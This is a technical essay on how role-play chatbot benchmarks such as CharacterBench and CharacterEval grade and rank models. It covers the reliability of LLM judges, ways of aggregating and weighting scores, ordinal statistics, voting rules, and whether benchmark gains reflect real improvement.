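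CharacterArena applies the same idea to whole conversations. Two models play the same character with the same simulated user, and a judge picks the better conversation. To check the judges, five annotators labelled each of 200 pairs. On the pairs where all five agreed, the best of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1, matched them 73.9% of the time. All three judges did worse as the annotators' agreement fell.

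If the judge's errors were random, they would only shrink the gaps between models. A model that people prefer in 70% of pairs would win

0.739 × 0.70 + 0.261 × 0.30 ≈ 0.60

of them with this judge, and the order would stay the same. But *CPO* reports the opposite pattern, with its trained models winning by more in CharacterArena than in a separate comparison by people. Ye and colleagues put this down partly to disagreement among the people, which would indeed narrow the human margins.

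A bias shared by judge models, possibly a preference for longer replies, could also produce it. The models that Ye and colleagues trained by direct preference optimisation wrote replies up to the length limit and scored higher on both CharacterEval and CharacterBench. The team suspects that judges favour length. If so, Dorota's short sentences lowered her score, and voting or grading in groups won't remove the error because it is always in the same direction.

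### The ceiling set by people

A judge's correlation with people also depends on how reliable the people are. Write a person's grade as *H* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the grade that many careful raters would settle on and *e* is that person's random error. The reliability *R* is the share of the variation in *H* that comes from *T*. If the judge's grades *J* are unrelated to the random errors, then

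corr(*J*, *H*) = corr(*J*, *T*) × √*R*

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the judge's measured correlation with people can't exceed √*R*, even if the judge is perfect.

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five annotators familiar with role-play rated how natural rewritten character lines sounded, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.561. If that is taken as the reliability of one rater, the highest correlation a model judge could be expected to reach with one rater's scores is √0.561 ≈ 0.75.

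This makes CharacterJudge's 0.52 on human-likeness hard to interpret. With two raters per reply and a reliability of 0.561 each, the ceiling would be about 0.85, leaving CharacterJudge plenty of room to improve. With a reliability of 0.131, which Bonzi and colleagues found for naturalness in medical dialogues, the ceiling would be about 0.48, below CharacterJudge's score. CharacterBench's raters must therefore have been more reliable than that, but without published agreement figures nobody can tell by how much.

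The formula also explains how a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Two people with a reliability of 0.36 correlate with each other at 0.36, but a perfect judge correlates with each of them at 0.60. In the hotel and restaurant study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, annotators matched the judge models' choices 59.0% of the time and each other's only 47.4%. Ties also contributed to this gap, since the judges called far fewer of them than the annotators did.

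In that study, the two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, chose the same conversation in 74% of pairs. Their shared choice matched the human choice in 83.2% of those pairs, excluding ties. A benchmark could use the models' choice where they agree and have people judge the remaining pairs.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges' grades are closer to people's. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing models, GPT-5.1's grades correlated with two annotators' at 0.82 and 0.84, and the annotators' grades correlated with each other at 0.88. By the formula above, a perfect judge would have reached about 0.94. GPT-5.1 fell short of that by much less than GPT-4 did on CharacterBench, although the two studies graded different qualities.

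High agreement can also come from an easy test. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority of three annotators on 95% of comparisons between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Chat. The majority preferred Opus in 95% of those comparisons, and the judge preferred it in all of them. Always choosing Opus would have produced the same agreement, so this result doesn't show whether the judge can separate two nearly equal models.

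Li and colleagues repeated the kind of judge swap that upset CharacterEval's ranking, this time with three recent models grading the same conversations from 0 to 100:

| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | MEMROLE-32B | HER-RL | MEMROLE-8B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.49 | 64.25 | 52.84 | 52.75 | 45.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.03 | 62.74 | 51.32 | 52.06 | 44.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.38 | 70.36 | 57.28 | 59.11 | 50.03 |

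All three judges rank the models in the same order, except that HER-RL and MEMROLE-8B, which GPT-5.5 scored only 0.09 apart, swap places. Claude shows little sign of favouring itself. Its lead over MEMROLE-32B is 9.3 points when it is the judge, 9.0 under DeepSeek and 8.2 under GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's grades are four to seven points higher than GPT-5.5's for the same conversations, so a score of 57 from one judge can't be compared with a score of 53 from another. In murder-mystery games, judges can also rank role-play similarly but give different scores. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges' role-play scores correlated strongly, but their kappa, which counts only exact matches, was 0.47.

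## Combining the ratings into one score

A role-play benchmark collects thousands of grades and usually publishes one score per model. Computing that score takes four steps: averaging over the raters of each reply, averaging over the replies, converting every dimension to the same scale, and combining the dimensions. Each step discards information, and the choices made in the last two can change which model ranks first.

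### Averaging over raters

If *k* raters grade the same reply, the usual result is the mean of their grades:

*g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ) / *k*

Grades of 1 and 5 give a 3, and so do two 3s, so the mean hides how far the raters disagreed.

Some of the spread in ratings may not reflect taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found that identical text received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. People may have no real opinion about a routine greeting like "Evening, kid", in which case a mean rating of 3 would be very weak evidence of its quality.

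CharacterBench's judge model grades each reply ten times and uses the most common grade as the score, which can hide disagreement among the grades. If a reply gets four 5s, three 2s and three 1s, its score is 5, but the mean is 2.9.

Researchers can correct for harsh and generous raters by standardising each rater's grades before averaging:

*z* = (*x* − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

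Standardising each rater's scores gives −1.2, 0 and 1.2 both for a harsh rater who scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and for a generous one who scores them 3, 4 and 5. This works if both raters graded the same or similar replies. If each rater graded only one model, standardising would give every model an average of zero and erase the differences between models.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small preferences. A rater who gives 4, 4, 4 and 5 has a *z*-score of 1.7 for the 5, while a rater who gives 1, 1, 5 and 5 has a *z*-score of 1.0 for each 5, although the second rater's preference was much stronger.

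*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) draws on economics to argue that ratings can be averaged across people only if the raters share a scale and agree on the best and worst possible outcomes. A translation study can show every rater a correct and an incorrect translation, but a character can be played well in too many ways for one example to set the top of the scale.

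### Averaging over replies

Over *N* replies, the usual choice is again the mean:

*m* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / *N*

The mean is a poor guide to how often a character fails badly, because four replies graded 4 have the same mean as three 5s and a 1. In CharacterBench's Chinese results, Claude-3-opus and Baichuan-NPC score 3.98 and 3.83 on memory, only 0.15 apart. But when Zhou and colleagues had people grade replies to build the benchmark, 17% of Claude's memory replies contradicted the conversation, against 34% of Baichuan-NPC's. The comparison is rough because the averages come from the judge model and a different set of replies.

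Missing grades require another choice about how to combine the ratings. Suppose raters give ten of Dorota's replies a 4 for human-likeness. Only one of the ten calls for memory, and it gets a 1 for that, so the other nine have no memory grade.

| Order of averaging | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Average each dimension, then average the two dimensions | (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.50 |
| Pool all eleven grades | 41 / 11 = 3.73 |
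| Average each reply, then average the ten replies | (9 × 4 + 2.5) / 10 = 3.85 |

CharacterEval and CharacterBench average the ratings for each dimension separately. This keeps frequently rated dimensions from outweighing rarely rated ones, but the memory score may then depend on only a few replies.

*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) scores each task separately. It leaves out any dimension that graders can't assess there and divides by the weights that remain:

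score = (sum of *w* × *s* over the assessable dimensions) / (sum of *w* over the same dimensions)

In role-play, leaving out the memory grade would be fair when the user's message gives no occasion for memory, but unfair when the character avoids the subject. If the user asks what to take on Sunday and the character, Dorota, complains about her knees, she should get a low memory grade, but she would get none if graders judged only from her reply. Graders should use the user's message, not the reply, to decide whether memory applies.

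Song and colleagues tested characters from five novels. They average the scores within each novel, then give the novels equal weight. Otherwise, a novel with hundreds of test questions would count for more than one with a few dozen. The same problem arises when a few popular characters supply most of a benchmark's conversations.

### Putting the dimensions on one scale

CharacterBench grades morality on two points, human-likeness on five, and other dimensions on three or four. Zhou and colleagues say that they normalised every score to five points, but they don't say how. There are two obvious ways to convert a grade *s* on a scale of *K* points:

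multiplying: *s* × 5 / *K*

stretching: 1 + 4 × (*s* − 1) / (*K* − 1)

Both turn the highest grade into a 5, but they treat the lowest grade differently:

| Scale | Lowest grade after multiplying | Lowest grade after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.50 | 1 |
| 3 points | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 points | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 points | 1.00 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues almost certainly multiplied, at least for the two-point dimensions, because 19 of the 36 Chinese morality scores are values that stretching could not produce. Each score rests on 250 replies, so one more safe reply raises the two-point average by 1/250, which becomes 0.01 after multiplying and 0.016 after stretching. Multiplying can therefore produce every two-decimal score from 2.50 up, while stretching skips some. For example, stretching can give 4.82 or 4.84 but not 4.83, which is GLM-4's score for morality stability.

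This makes the morality scores look closer than they are. The lowest and highest scores for morality stability, 4.58 and 4.92, correspond to 42 and 8 unsafe replies out of 250. The lowest-scoring model was unsafe about five times as often as the highest-scoring one, but their published scores differ by only 0.34. Stretching the scores would have made the difference 0.54.

The method can decide a close ranking, as with these two invented models:

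| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 80% | 95% |
| Human-likeness | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Average if morality is multiplied | (4.50 + 3.40) / 2 = 3.95 | (4.88 + 3.00) / 2 = 3.94 |
| Average if morality is stretched | (4.20 + 3.40) / 2 = 3.80 | (4.80 + 3.00) / 2 = 3.90 |

If Zhou and colleagues multiplied the scores in every dimension, converting them to the stretched scale doesn't change the order of the top three models in CharacterBench's Chinese ranking. The models' averages fall from 3.82, 3.80 and 3.79 to 3.73, 3.70 and 3.68.

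Multiplying also complicates comparisons between scales. *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour* (2023) had people rate images on different scales and multiplied the three-point ratings by 1.667 to compare them with five-point ones. The three-point ratings came out significantly higher. The multiplication may explain part of the difference, because it moves the middle of the three-point scale from 2 to 3.33, while the middle of a five-point scale is 3.

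### Weighting the dimensions

Once the dimensions share a scale, the usual overall score is a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*_D*s*_D, where the weights add up to 1

CharacterBench uses the plain mean of its thirteen columns, so aspects with more columns count for more. Persona has four columns and makes up 31% of the total, while memory has one and makes up 8%. The other four aspects make up 15% each. Zhou and colleagues give no argument that persona matters four times as much as memory.

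The Chinese results change under other weights. The middle column of scores below weights the six aspects equally, and the last column uses only memory consistency, human-likeness and engagement.

| Model | Published average | Six aspects, equal weight | Memory, human-likeness and engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-opus | **3.82** | 3.79 | 3.42 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.80 | **3.80** | 3.58 |
| Llama3-70B | 3.79 | 3.76 | **3.62** |
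| GLM-4 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.56 |

Different weights put different models first. Claude-3-opus is first in the published ranking but seventh of the eighteen models on the three dimensions that matter most to a companion app.

Some of the changes at the top are more meaningful than others. If grades vary by about a point from reply to reply, the gap between two models' published averages has a standard error of about 0.025. Claude's lead of 0.02 over Qwen2-72B is smaller than that, and with equal weights Qwen leads by only 0.006 (3.800 against 3.794), so the two are practically tied. Llama3-70B's lead of 0.20 over Claude in the last column is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of test replies. It could still come from the judge model, which is weakest on human-likeness and engagement.

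A modest shift in weight changes which model ranks first. Moving about 15% of the weight from the thirteen-column average to those three dimensions puts Qwen2-72B first, and moving about 19% puts Llama3-70B first.

The ranking of newer models also depends on the weights. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports English CharacterBench scores in which GPT-5-Chat has the highest average, 3.87. With equal weight on the six aspects, GPT-5-Chat drops to fourth with 3.78, and Llama-3.3-70B leads with 3.80. On memory, human-likeness and engagement alone, Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, 3.60 to 3.59. All these gaps are within the noise, so the order of the leading models mostly reflects the weights and luck.

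Benchmark makers can check whether a ranking depends on the weights before they publish it. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build games from a written design, scores each game by inspecting its code, replaying recorded play and having an agent play it freely. Because the total is a weighted sum, one agent beats another under every possible weighting exactly when it is ahead on every kind of evidence. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the first three places in that order under every weighting. Two lower-ranked agents swapped places depending on the weights, because one was ahead by 68.4 to 61.0 on the code and behind by 49.3 to 54.6 on how the game ran.

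A model that ranks first on every score stays first however the scores are weighted. CharacterBench's winner, Claude-3-opus, does not meet this condition, because eight other models score higher on human-likeness. CharacterEval's winner, BC-NPC-Turbo, meets it for the three group averages, which are conversational ability, character consistency and attractiveness. It does not meet it for single dimensions, because GPT-4 scores well above it on communication skills.

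Developers can also learn the weights from people's preferences. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, fits a separate set of non-negative weights for each kind of writing task so that the total scores reflect which of two texts people preferred. A role-play benchmark could do this for each use. If users of a companion app usually prefer a reply that takes the allergy into account to a funnier one that doesn't, and players of a comedy game prefer the joke, the two groups need different weights. The weights are hard to estimate when dimensions rise and fall together, as human-likeness and engagement do, because people's choices don't show which dimension they were responding to.

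### Spread as a hidden weight

Equal weights don't give dimensions equal influence on the ranking. In the Chinese results, human-likeness runs from 2.21 to 3.36 and morality stability from 4.58 to 4.92. Going from the worst score to the best raises a model's average by

1.15 / 13 = 0.088 for human-likeness

0.34 / 13 = 0.026 for morality stability

Human-likeness therefore affects the ranking more than three times as much, although both have a weight of 1/13. Part of the difference comes from converting the scores to five points, which gives the two-point scale a range of 2.5 points, compared with 4 for the five-point scale.

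*CoEvoBench* (2026), which combines scores from five tests of AI agents, corrects for spread with two reference models, a weak one and a stronger one. If their scores on test *b* are *B*_b and *I*_b, the weight is

*w*_b = [1 / (*I*_b − *B*_b)] / (the sum of 1 / (*I* − *B*) over all tests)

Each test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the weak and strong references' scores, so moving from the weak reference's score to the strong one's adds the same amount to the total on every test. The weights run from 7% to 29%, so the widest gap was about four times the narrowest.

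With the worst and best scores as references, the formula weights human-likeness at 23% and morality stability at 77%. That might suit a safety team, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants to chat with a baker character. The formula also magnifies noise, because two models can score close together on a dimension that simply doesn't distinguish models well.

### Whether grades can be averaged

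All these averages treat grades as distances, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4. But grades are *ordinal*, which means that their order carries information and the size of the steps may not. CharacterBench's four memory grades show the problem. Suppose two models each answer ten questions about who fixed Dorota's oven:

| Reply | Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
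| "Some repairman, kid." | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "Don't get me started on that oven." | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Somebody in the family." | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| "Marek, my nephew." | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| *Mean grade* | | *3.4* | *3.2* |

Model A has the higher mean grade, but a false answer may be much worse than a vague one. If the four kinds of reply are worth 0, 6, 8 and 10, model B scores higher, averaging 8.4 to model A's 8.0. The grades alone don't show which values are right.

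Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed the articles mentioning Likert scales (ratings such as 1 to 5) in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. They show that this can produce differences that don't exist, miss real ones and reverse the order of two averages. In one of their examples, the usual analysis and an ordinal one ranked two films in opposite orders.

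Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging ratings can reverse the order of two models even when the grades are equally spaced. Suppose a rater privately values each reply at a precise number between 0 and 5, then rounds it up to the next whole grade. If the rater values every reply from model X at 2.9, and half of model Y's replies at 2.1 and half at 3.1, X has the higher average before rounding (2.9 against 2.6), but Y has the higher average after it (3.5 against 3).

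| | True average | Grades | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.9 | all 3 | 3.0 |
| Model Y | 2.6 | half 3, half 4 | 3.5 |

Rounding ratings to whole grades can reverse the order of two models' average scores only when their true averages are less than one grade apart, as they usually are when researchers compare good models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, which avoid the rounding. They also cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified it.

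A standard defence of averaging is that researchers often analyse ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers with little loss, particularly on scales of five or more levels. Jones (2021) notes this but adds that recent demonstrations have found serious errors. The defence covers little of CharacterBench, because only human-likeness and engagement have five levels. The other eleven columns have two, three or four. A two-point scale has only one step, so it can't have uneven steps between levels, and the problem mostly affects the nine columns with three or four levels.

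A more useful check is to count how many replies reach each grade. If one model has at least as many replies as another at or above every grade, it scores at least as high however the grades are spaced. Neither model A nor model B meets this condition, since A has more replies graded 4 and B has more graded 2 or higher. If benchmark makers published the number of replies at each grade, readers could see which rankings depend on the spacing.

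### Ordinal models

Statisticians have models that don't assume equal steps, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit them with free software. A common one, the ordered probit, assumes that each reply has a hidden quality. The quality varies in a bell curve around the model's average *μ*, and a set of thresholds *τ* cuts the curve into grades:

P(grade is *j* or lower) = Φ(*τ*ⱼ − *μ*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The data determine where the thresholds fall, so the distance between a 1 and a 2 can differ from the distance between a 3 and a 4.

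Morality needs only one threshold, so the published scores are enough for an example. With the threshold at zero, the share of safe replies is Φ(*μ*). On morality stability, the least safe model gives 83.2% safe replies, so its *μ* is 0.96, and the safest gives 96.8%, so its *μ* is 1.85. The gap of 0.89 is the same as that between a model that is safe 50% of the time and one that is safe 81% of the time. The plain mean can therefore understate large differences in quality near the top of a scale.

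Fitting ordinal models to the longer scales requires the original grades, which CharacterBench's tables don't include. The models also assume a bell curve, which may not describe a character who is usually excellent and occasionally terrible. They produce a separate *μ* for each dimension, so someone still has to choose weights to combine them into one score.

### Minimums and geometric means

A weighted sum lets a strength make up for any weakness. That is how the walnut roll and the numbered list tied at 3.0.

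Benchmark makers can require a minimum score on some dimensions and rank only the models that pass. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents* uses a similar rule in its training reward. A reply in the wrong format gets no credit for its reasoning or its acting. The rubric also caps the score of a reply that confuses the brackets for gestures with the brackets for private thoughts.

Suppose a company requires at least 92% safe replies on both of CharacterBench's morality dimensions (4.80 after conversion) and then ranks the remaining models on memory, human-likeness and engagement. Llama3-70B, which led with 3.62 without this requirement, is excluded because only 88% of its replies were safe when the character's profile was toxic. Qwen2-72B then ranks first with 3.58. Claude-3-opus scores exactly 4.80 on the toxic-profile dimension, so one more unsafe reply would have excluded it. With 250 replies,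 a 92% pass rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so models near the threshold need a larger test.

A *geometric mean* penalises weak spots without a cut-off. For three dimensions it is

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃)^(1/3)

| Reply | Grades | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut roll | 4, 4, 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Numbered list | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Poppy seed | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

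The numbered list now scores slightly higher than the walnut roll. The penalty for a low rating depends on where the scale starts. If raters had used 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the walnut roll would have a 0 for memory and its geometric mean would be 0, while the list's would be 1.6. Converting a two-point scale by multiplication makes the penalty small, because the worst possible grade becomes 2.5.

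*WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video generators, uses a weighted version:

score = accuracy^0.8 × dynamics^0.2

In *WorldReasonBench*, dynamics measures how well a video shows a process and its causes. If dynamics halves and accuracy stays the same, the score falls by about 13%. *WorldReasonBench* also tries other exponents and formulas and compares the resulting rankings with one based on human preferences. Role-play benchmarks could test their weights the same way.

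### Scores from pairwise results

Raters who choose between two replies combine the dimensions in their heads, so no one has to set weights. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns their choices into scores by giving each model a strength *π*:

P(model *i* beats model *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

Zhou and colleagues, for example, compared three versions of CharacterGLM-6B: the original model, a version fine-tuned on the best-graded replies, and that fine-tuned version after preference training. In the last column, a tie counts as half a win.

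| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned against original | 38.4% | 22.9% | 38.7% | 49.9% |
| Preference-trained against original | 42.2% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Preference-trained against fine-tuned | 43.4% | 21.7% | 34.9% | 54.3% |

With the original's log-strength set to 0, the best fit gives the fine-tuned version about −0.01 and the preference-trained one about 0.16. Chess players use the same curve with different units, called *Elo* points:

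P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400))

*Δ* is the difference in Elo. One unit of log-strength equals about 174 Elo points, so preference training added about 28 points and fine-tuning alone added none. With roughly 400 turns per comparison, the standard error of the 28-point gain is at least 12 points.

Bradley–Terry scores depend on how often a model wins, not by how much. Suppose one model's Dorota is slightly funnier than another's in nine conversations but makes the serious mistake of recommending the walnut roll in the tenth. That model wins 90% of the time and gets a much higher score than the duller, safer one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue more generally that people may prefer the system that wins less often if the other sometimes fails catastrophically.

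"The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation" proposes having raters combine the qualities themselves in one overall judgment. Each rater sees a fixed sample of both systems' output and then estimates the probability of preferring one system to the other. The paper tested this on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, checking for five preferences that earlier work had suggested, such as larger models over smaller ones. This method recovered all five, while averaging grades from 1 to 5 recovered two. The test depends on those expectations being right, but the result is encouraging for role-play, where people can spend an evening with each of two characters and say which they would rather talk to again.

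### Voting

Another option is to treat each aspect as a voter that ranks the models. Nobody then has to assume that a point of memory equals a point of engagement, because only the order counts. The top three models in CharacterBench's Chinese results rank as follows:

| Aspect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B | Claude-3-opus |
| Knowledge | Qwen2-72B | Claude-3-opus | Llama3-70B |
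| Persona | Claude-3-opus | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
| Emotion | Claude-3-opus | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
| Morality | Qwen2-72B | Claude-3-opus | Llama3-70B |
| Believability | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B | Claude-3-opus |

Qwen2-72B beats Claude-3-opus on four of six aspects, Claude beats Llama3-70B on four, and Llama beats Qwen on four. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Some of the margins are only 0.01, so a rerun could easily break the cycle.

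The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model it beats on each aspect. With three models, first place is worth 2 points and second place 1, and all three finish with 6. Adding GPT-4 makes first place worth 3 points and changes the totals to 12 for Qwen, 11 for Claude and 10 for Llama. This breaks the tie, even though GPT-4 isn't first on any aspect and nothing about the other three has changed. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of AI agents, similarly warns that scores that depend on the best result among the candidates can change when the set of candidates changes.

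The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule escapes all such problems. With three or more candidates and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B.
- No single voter always decides.

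Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With the Borda count, the order of A and B can depend on where raters place a third model. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted average of grades, which also uses the size of the gaps between them. But using the gaps requires the assumptions about scales and steps that voting was meant to avoid.

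If each of the thirteen columns counts as one vote, instead of each of the six aspects, Claude beats every other model. Persona then has four votes instead of one, the same imbalance that helped Claude in the published average.

### Publishing a profile instead

A benchmark can also have no overall score. For CharacterEval, Tu and colleagues report only a score for each dimension and an average for each group of dimensions. These show each model's strengths, but the group averages still contain weights. Attractiveness has four dimensions, for example, so each counts for a quarter of its average.

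A profile lets readers choose weights that fit their purpose, although it makes more work for them and someone will usually turn it into a ranking anyway. BC-NPC-Turbo leads all three rated groups in CharacterEval, so a developer who saw only a total would probably pick it for any character. But a developer building a supportive companion might care most about communication skills and empathy, and GPT-4 averages 3.10 on those two while BC-NPC-Turbo averages 2.81.

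## Whether a higher score means a better character

A benchmark can weight its dimensions sensibly and still rank the wrong model first. Researchers can test for this by having people talk to the same models and comparing their ranking with the benchmark's. They can also train a model to score higher and ask people whether it has improved. Zhou and colleagues used both tests on CharacterBench.

### Comparing the ranking with people's

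They hired ten annotators, and each chatted in Chinese with two characters. Ten models played each character, in conversations of at least 20 turns, and the annotators then gave each model an overall grade from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the models by total grade and compared this ranking with those from CharacterBench and two older benchmarks. These are the rank correlations with the annotators' order:

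| Benchmark | Fictional characters | Other characters | All characters | Plausible range for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench | 0.825 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| SocialBench | 0.587 | 0.037 | 0.381 | −0.33 to 0.82 |
| CharacterEval | 0.192 | −0.344 | 0.214 | −0.48 to 0.74 |

The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals from Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation. For CharacterBench it gives

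*z* = ½ ln[(1 + 0.731) / (1 − 0.731)] = 0.93

0.93 ± 1.96 / √(10 − 3) = 0.19 to 1.67

and converting those limits back into correlations gives 0.19 to 0.93. So the true agreement could be close to perfect or quite weak. If people had ranked all eighteen models and the correlation had stayed the same, the range would still have been about 0.40 to 0.89.

Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, and CharacterBench's tau of 0.618 means that it put about 81% of them in the same order as the annotators did. SocialBench matched the annotators on about 68% of pairs and CharacterEval on about 57%. Random ordering would match them on 50% on average.

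Much of CharacterBench's agreement could come from one easy distinction. Its published Chinese averages put all six general-purpose models in this test above all four role-play models. Suppose the annotators did the same, and suppose a benchmark got only that split right and ordered the models within each group at random. The general models would have an average rank of 3.5 and the role-play models 8.5, so the expected rank correlation would be

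[0.6 × (3.5 − 5.5)² + 0.4 × (8.5 − 5.5)²] / 8.25 = 6.0 / 8.25 ≈ 0.73

where 8.25 is the variance of the ranks 1 to 10. That matches the observed figure almost exactly. The annotators may not have split the models so cleanly, and the correlation alone can't show whether they did. But a developer choosing between two good general models needs the order within the group, and 0.73 is weak evidence that CharacterBench gets that right.

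The human ranking is also noisy, because it is based on only about 20 conversations per model. CharacterEval's correlation for all characters is higher than its correlations for fictional and for other characters. This can happen with rank correlations, but it suggests that a few models swapping places would change the results a lot. CharacterEval covers only fiction, so its poor result on other characters is unsurprising, but its correlation of 0.192 on fictional characters is harder to explain.

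Zhou and colleagues were testing their own benchmark against its rivals, and one such test isn't enough to settle whether a higher score means a better character. Their annotators were also paid to finish at least 20 turns, while MiniMax reports that real conversations drop off at about that point. A stronger test would randomly assign real users to the models, as Meta's team did to check its engagement score. Even that would show only which characters people prefer, and those can still be bad for them.

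### Training on CharacterBench

For the second check, Zhou and colleagues started from CharacterGLM-6B, which had the lowest Chinese average of the eighteen models. They fine-tuned it to imitate 7,471 replies that had the highest human grade on their dimension. Then they had the fine-tuned model write ten replies to each of a fifth of the benchmark's training scripts. CharacterJudge graded the replies, and the researchers kept pairs whose grades differed by at least two points, or one point for morality. They used 3,679 such pairs for direct preference optimisation.

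In the live comparisons by ten annotators, the preference-trained model beat the original on 42.2% of turns and lost on 34.3%, with the rest tied. The version trained only to imitate the top-graded replies did not improve on the original.

People preferred the model trained on pairs the judge had picked, so the judge's grades must reflect something people care about. This preference-trained model's lead over the original alone is just under two standard errors. It also beat the imitation-trained model, and the evidence is a little stronger if that model and the original are treated as equally good, as their near-tie suggests. Pooling the two comparisons then gives a lead of 8.2 points over about 800 turns, with a standard error of about 3.1, or slightly more if turns within a conversation resemble each other.

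The gain is modest in practice. In a 20-turn conversation, the trained model would write the better reply about 8.4 times and the worse one about 6.9 times. The model was also weak to begin with and had many faults that were easy to fix, so the same training might do much less for a model near the top of the ranking.

Why imitation failed is less clear. Graders rated each of the 7,471 replies on only one dimension, so a reply with full marks for memory could still have been dull. Imitation also trains a model only on good replies, without the examples of what to avoid that preference training provides.

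### Gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two projects from January 2026 used very different reward functions.

*Character-R1* uses rewards that a program can calculate. Before replying, the model has to name its focus from a list of ten, such as memory, style or emotion, and describe it briefly. It gets one reward for naming the right focus, another for sharing words with a reference description, and a third for sharing words with a reference reply. The third is surprising, since earlier studies found that word overlap is a weak indicator of dialogue quality. It still seems to have helped here, because human-likeness and engagement scores were about 0.2 points lower when the researchers removed it.

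They trained two small models on 650 CharacterBench samples and tested them on the same benchmark:

| | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama-3.2-3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.59 | 4.28 |
| Fact accuracy | 2.36 | 2.69 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Human-likeness | 3.12 | 3.03 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Engagement | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 2.97 |
| Average of all thirteen columns | 3.73 | 3.83 | 3.68 | 3.80 |

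The average scores for Qwen and Llama both rose by about 0.1. Memory and fact accuracy accounted for about 60% of Qwen's gain, while its human-likeness score fell slightly. Llama's engagement score fell by 0.35, and a companion app user would probably notice that drop sooner than the better memory.

The ten focuses correspond to CharacterBench's dimensions, which is how the researchers got the right answers without new annotation. So the training partly teaches the model to recognise what a test question is testing. This helps when someone asks Dorota who fixed her oven, but may help much less when a user mentions Sunday's cake and nothing marks the message as a memory question. Qwen's average on SocialBench rose from 0.727 to 0.769 without training on that benchmark, so some of the skill does carry over.

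After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.83 on CharacterBench, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.79. But Gemini was ahead by 0.58 on human-likeness and 0.31 on engagement, so I doubt many users would rather talk to the Qwen model.

In a small human evaluation, four graduate students held four-turn conversations with 20 characters on each of five models, then judged each other's conversations without knowing which model had produced them. A model won a comparison only if it was better on both knowledge and style, and Character-R1 was among the best. But four turns leave almost nothing to remember, so the students could not confirm the largest gain, which was in memory. They also did not rate human-likeness or engagement.

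*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to set the reward. For each context, the judge compares the model's new reply with one from a frozen copy that had only imitation training. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The judge writes its own criteria for each scene before deciding. On 4,739 pairs labelled by experts, judgments made with scene-specific criteria matched the experts' 86% of the time, compared with 60% for fixed criteria.

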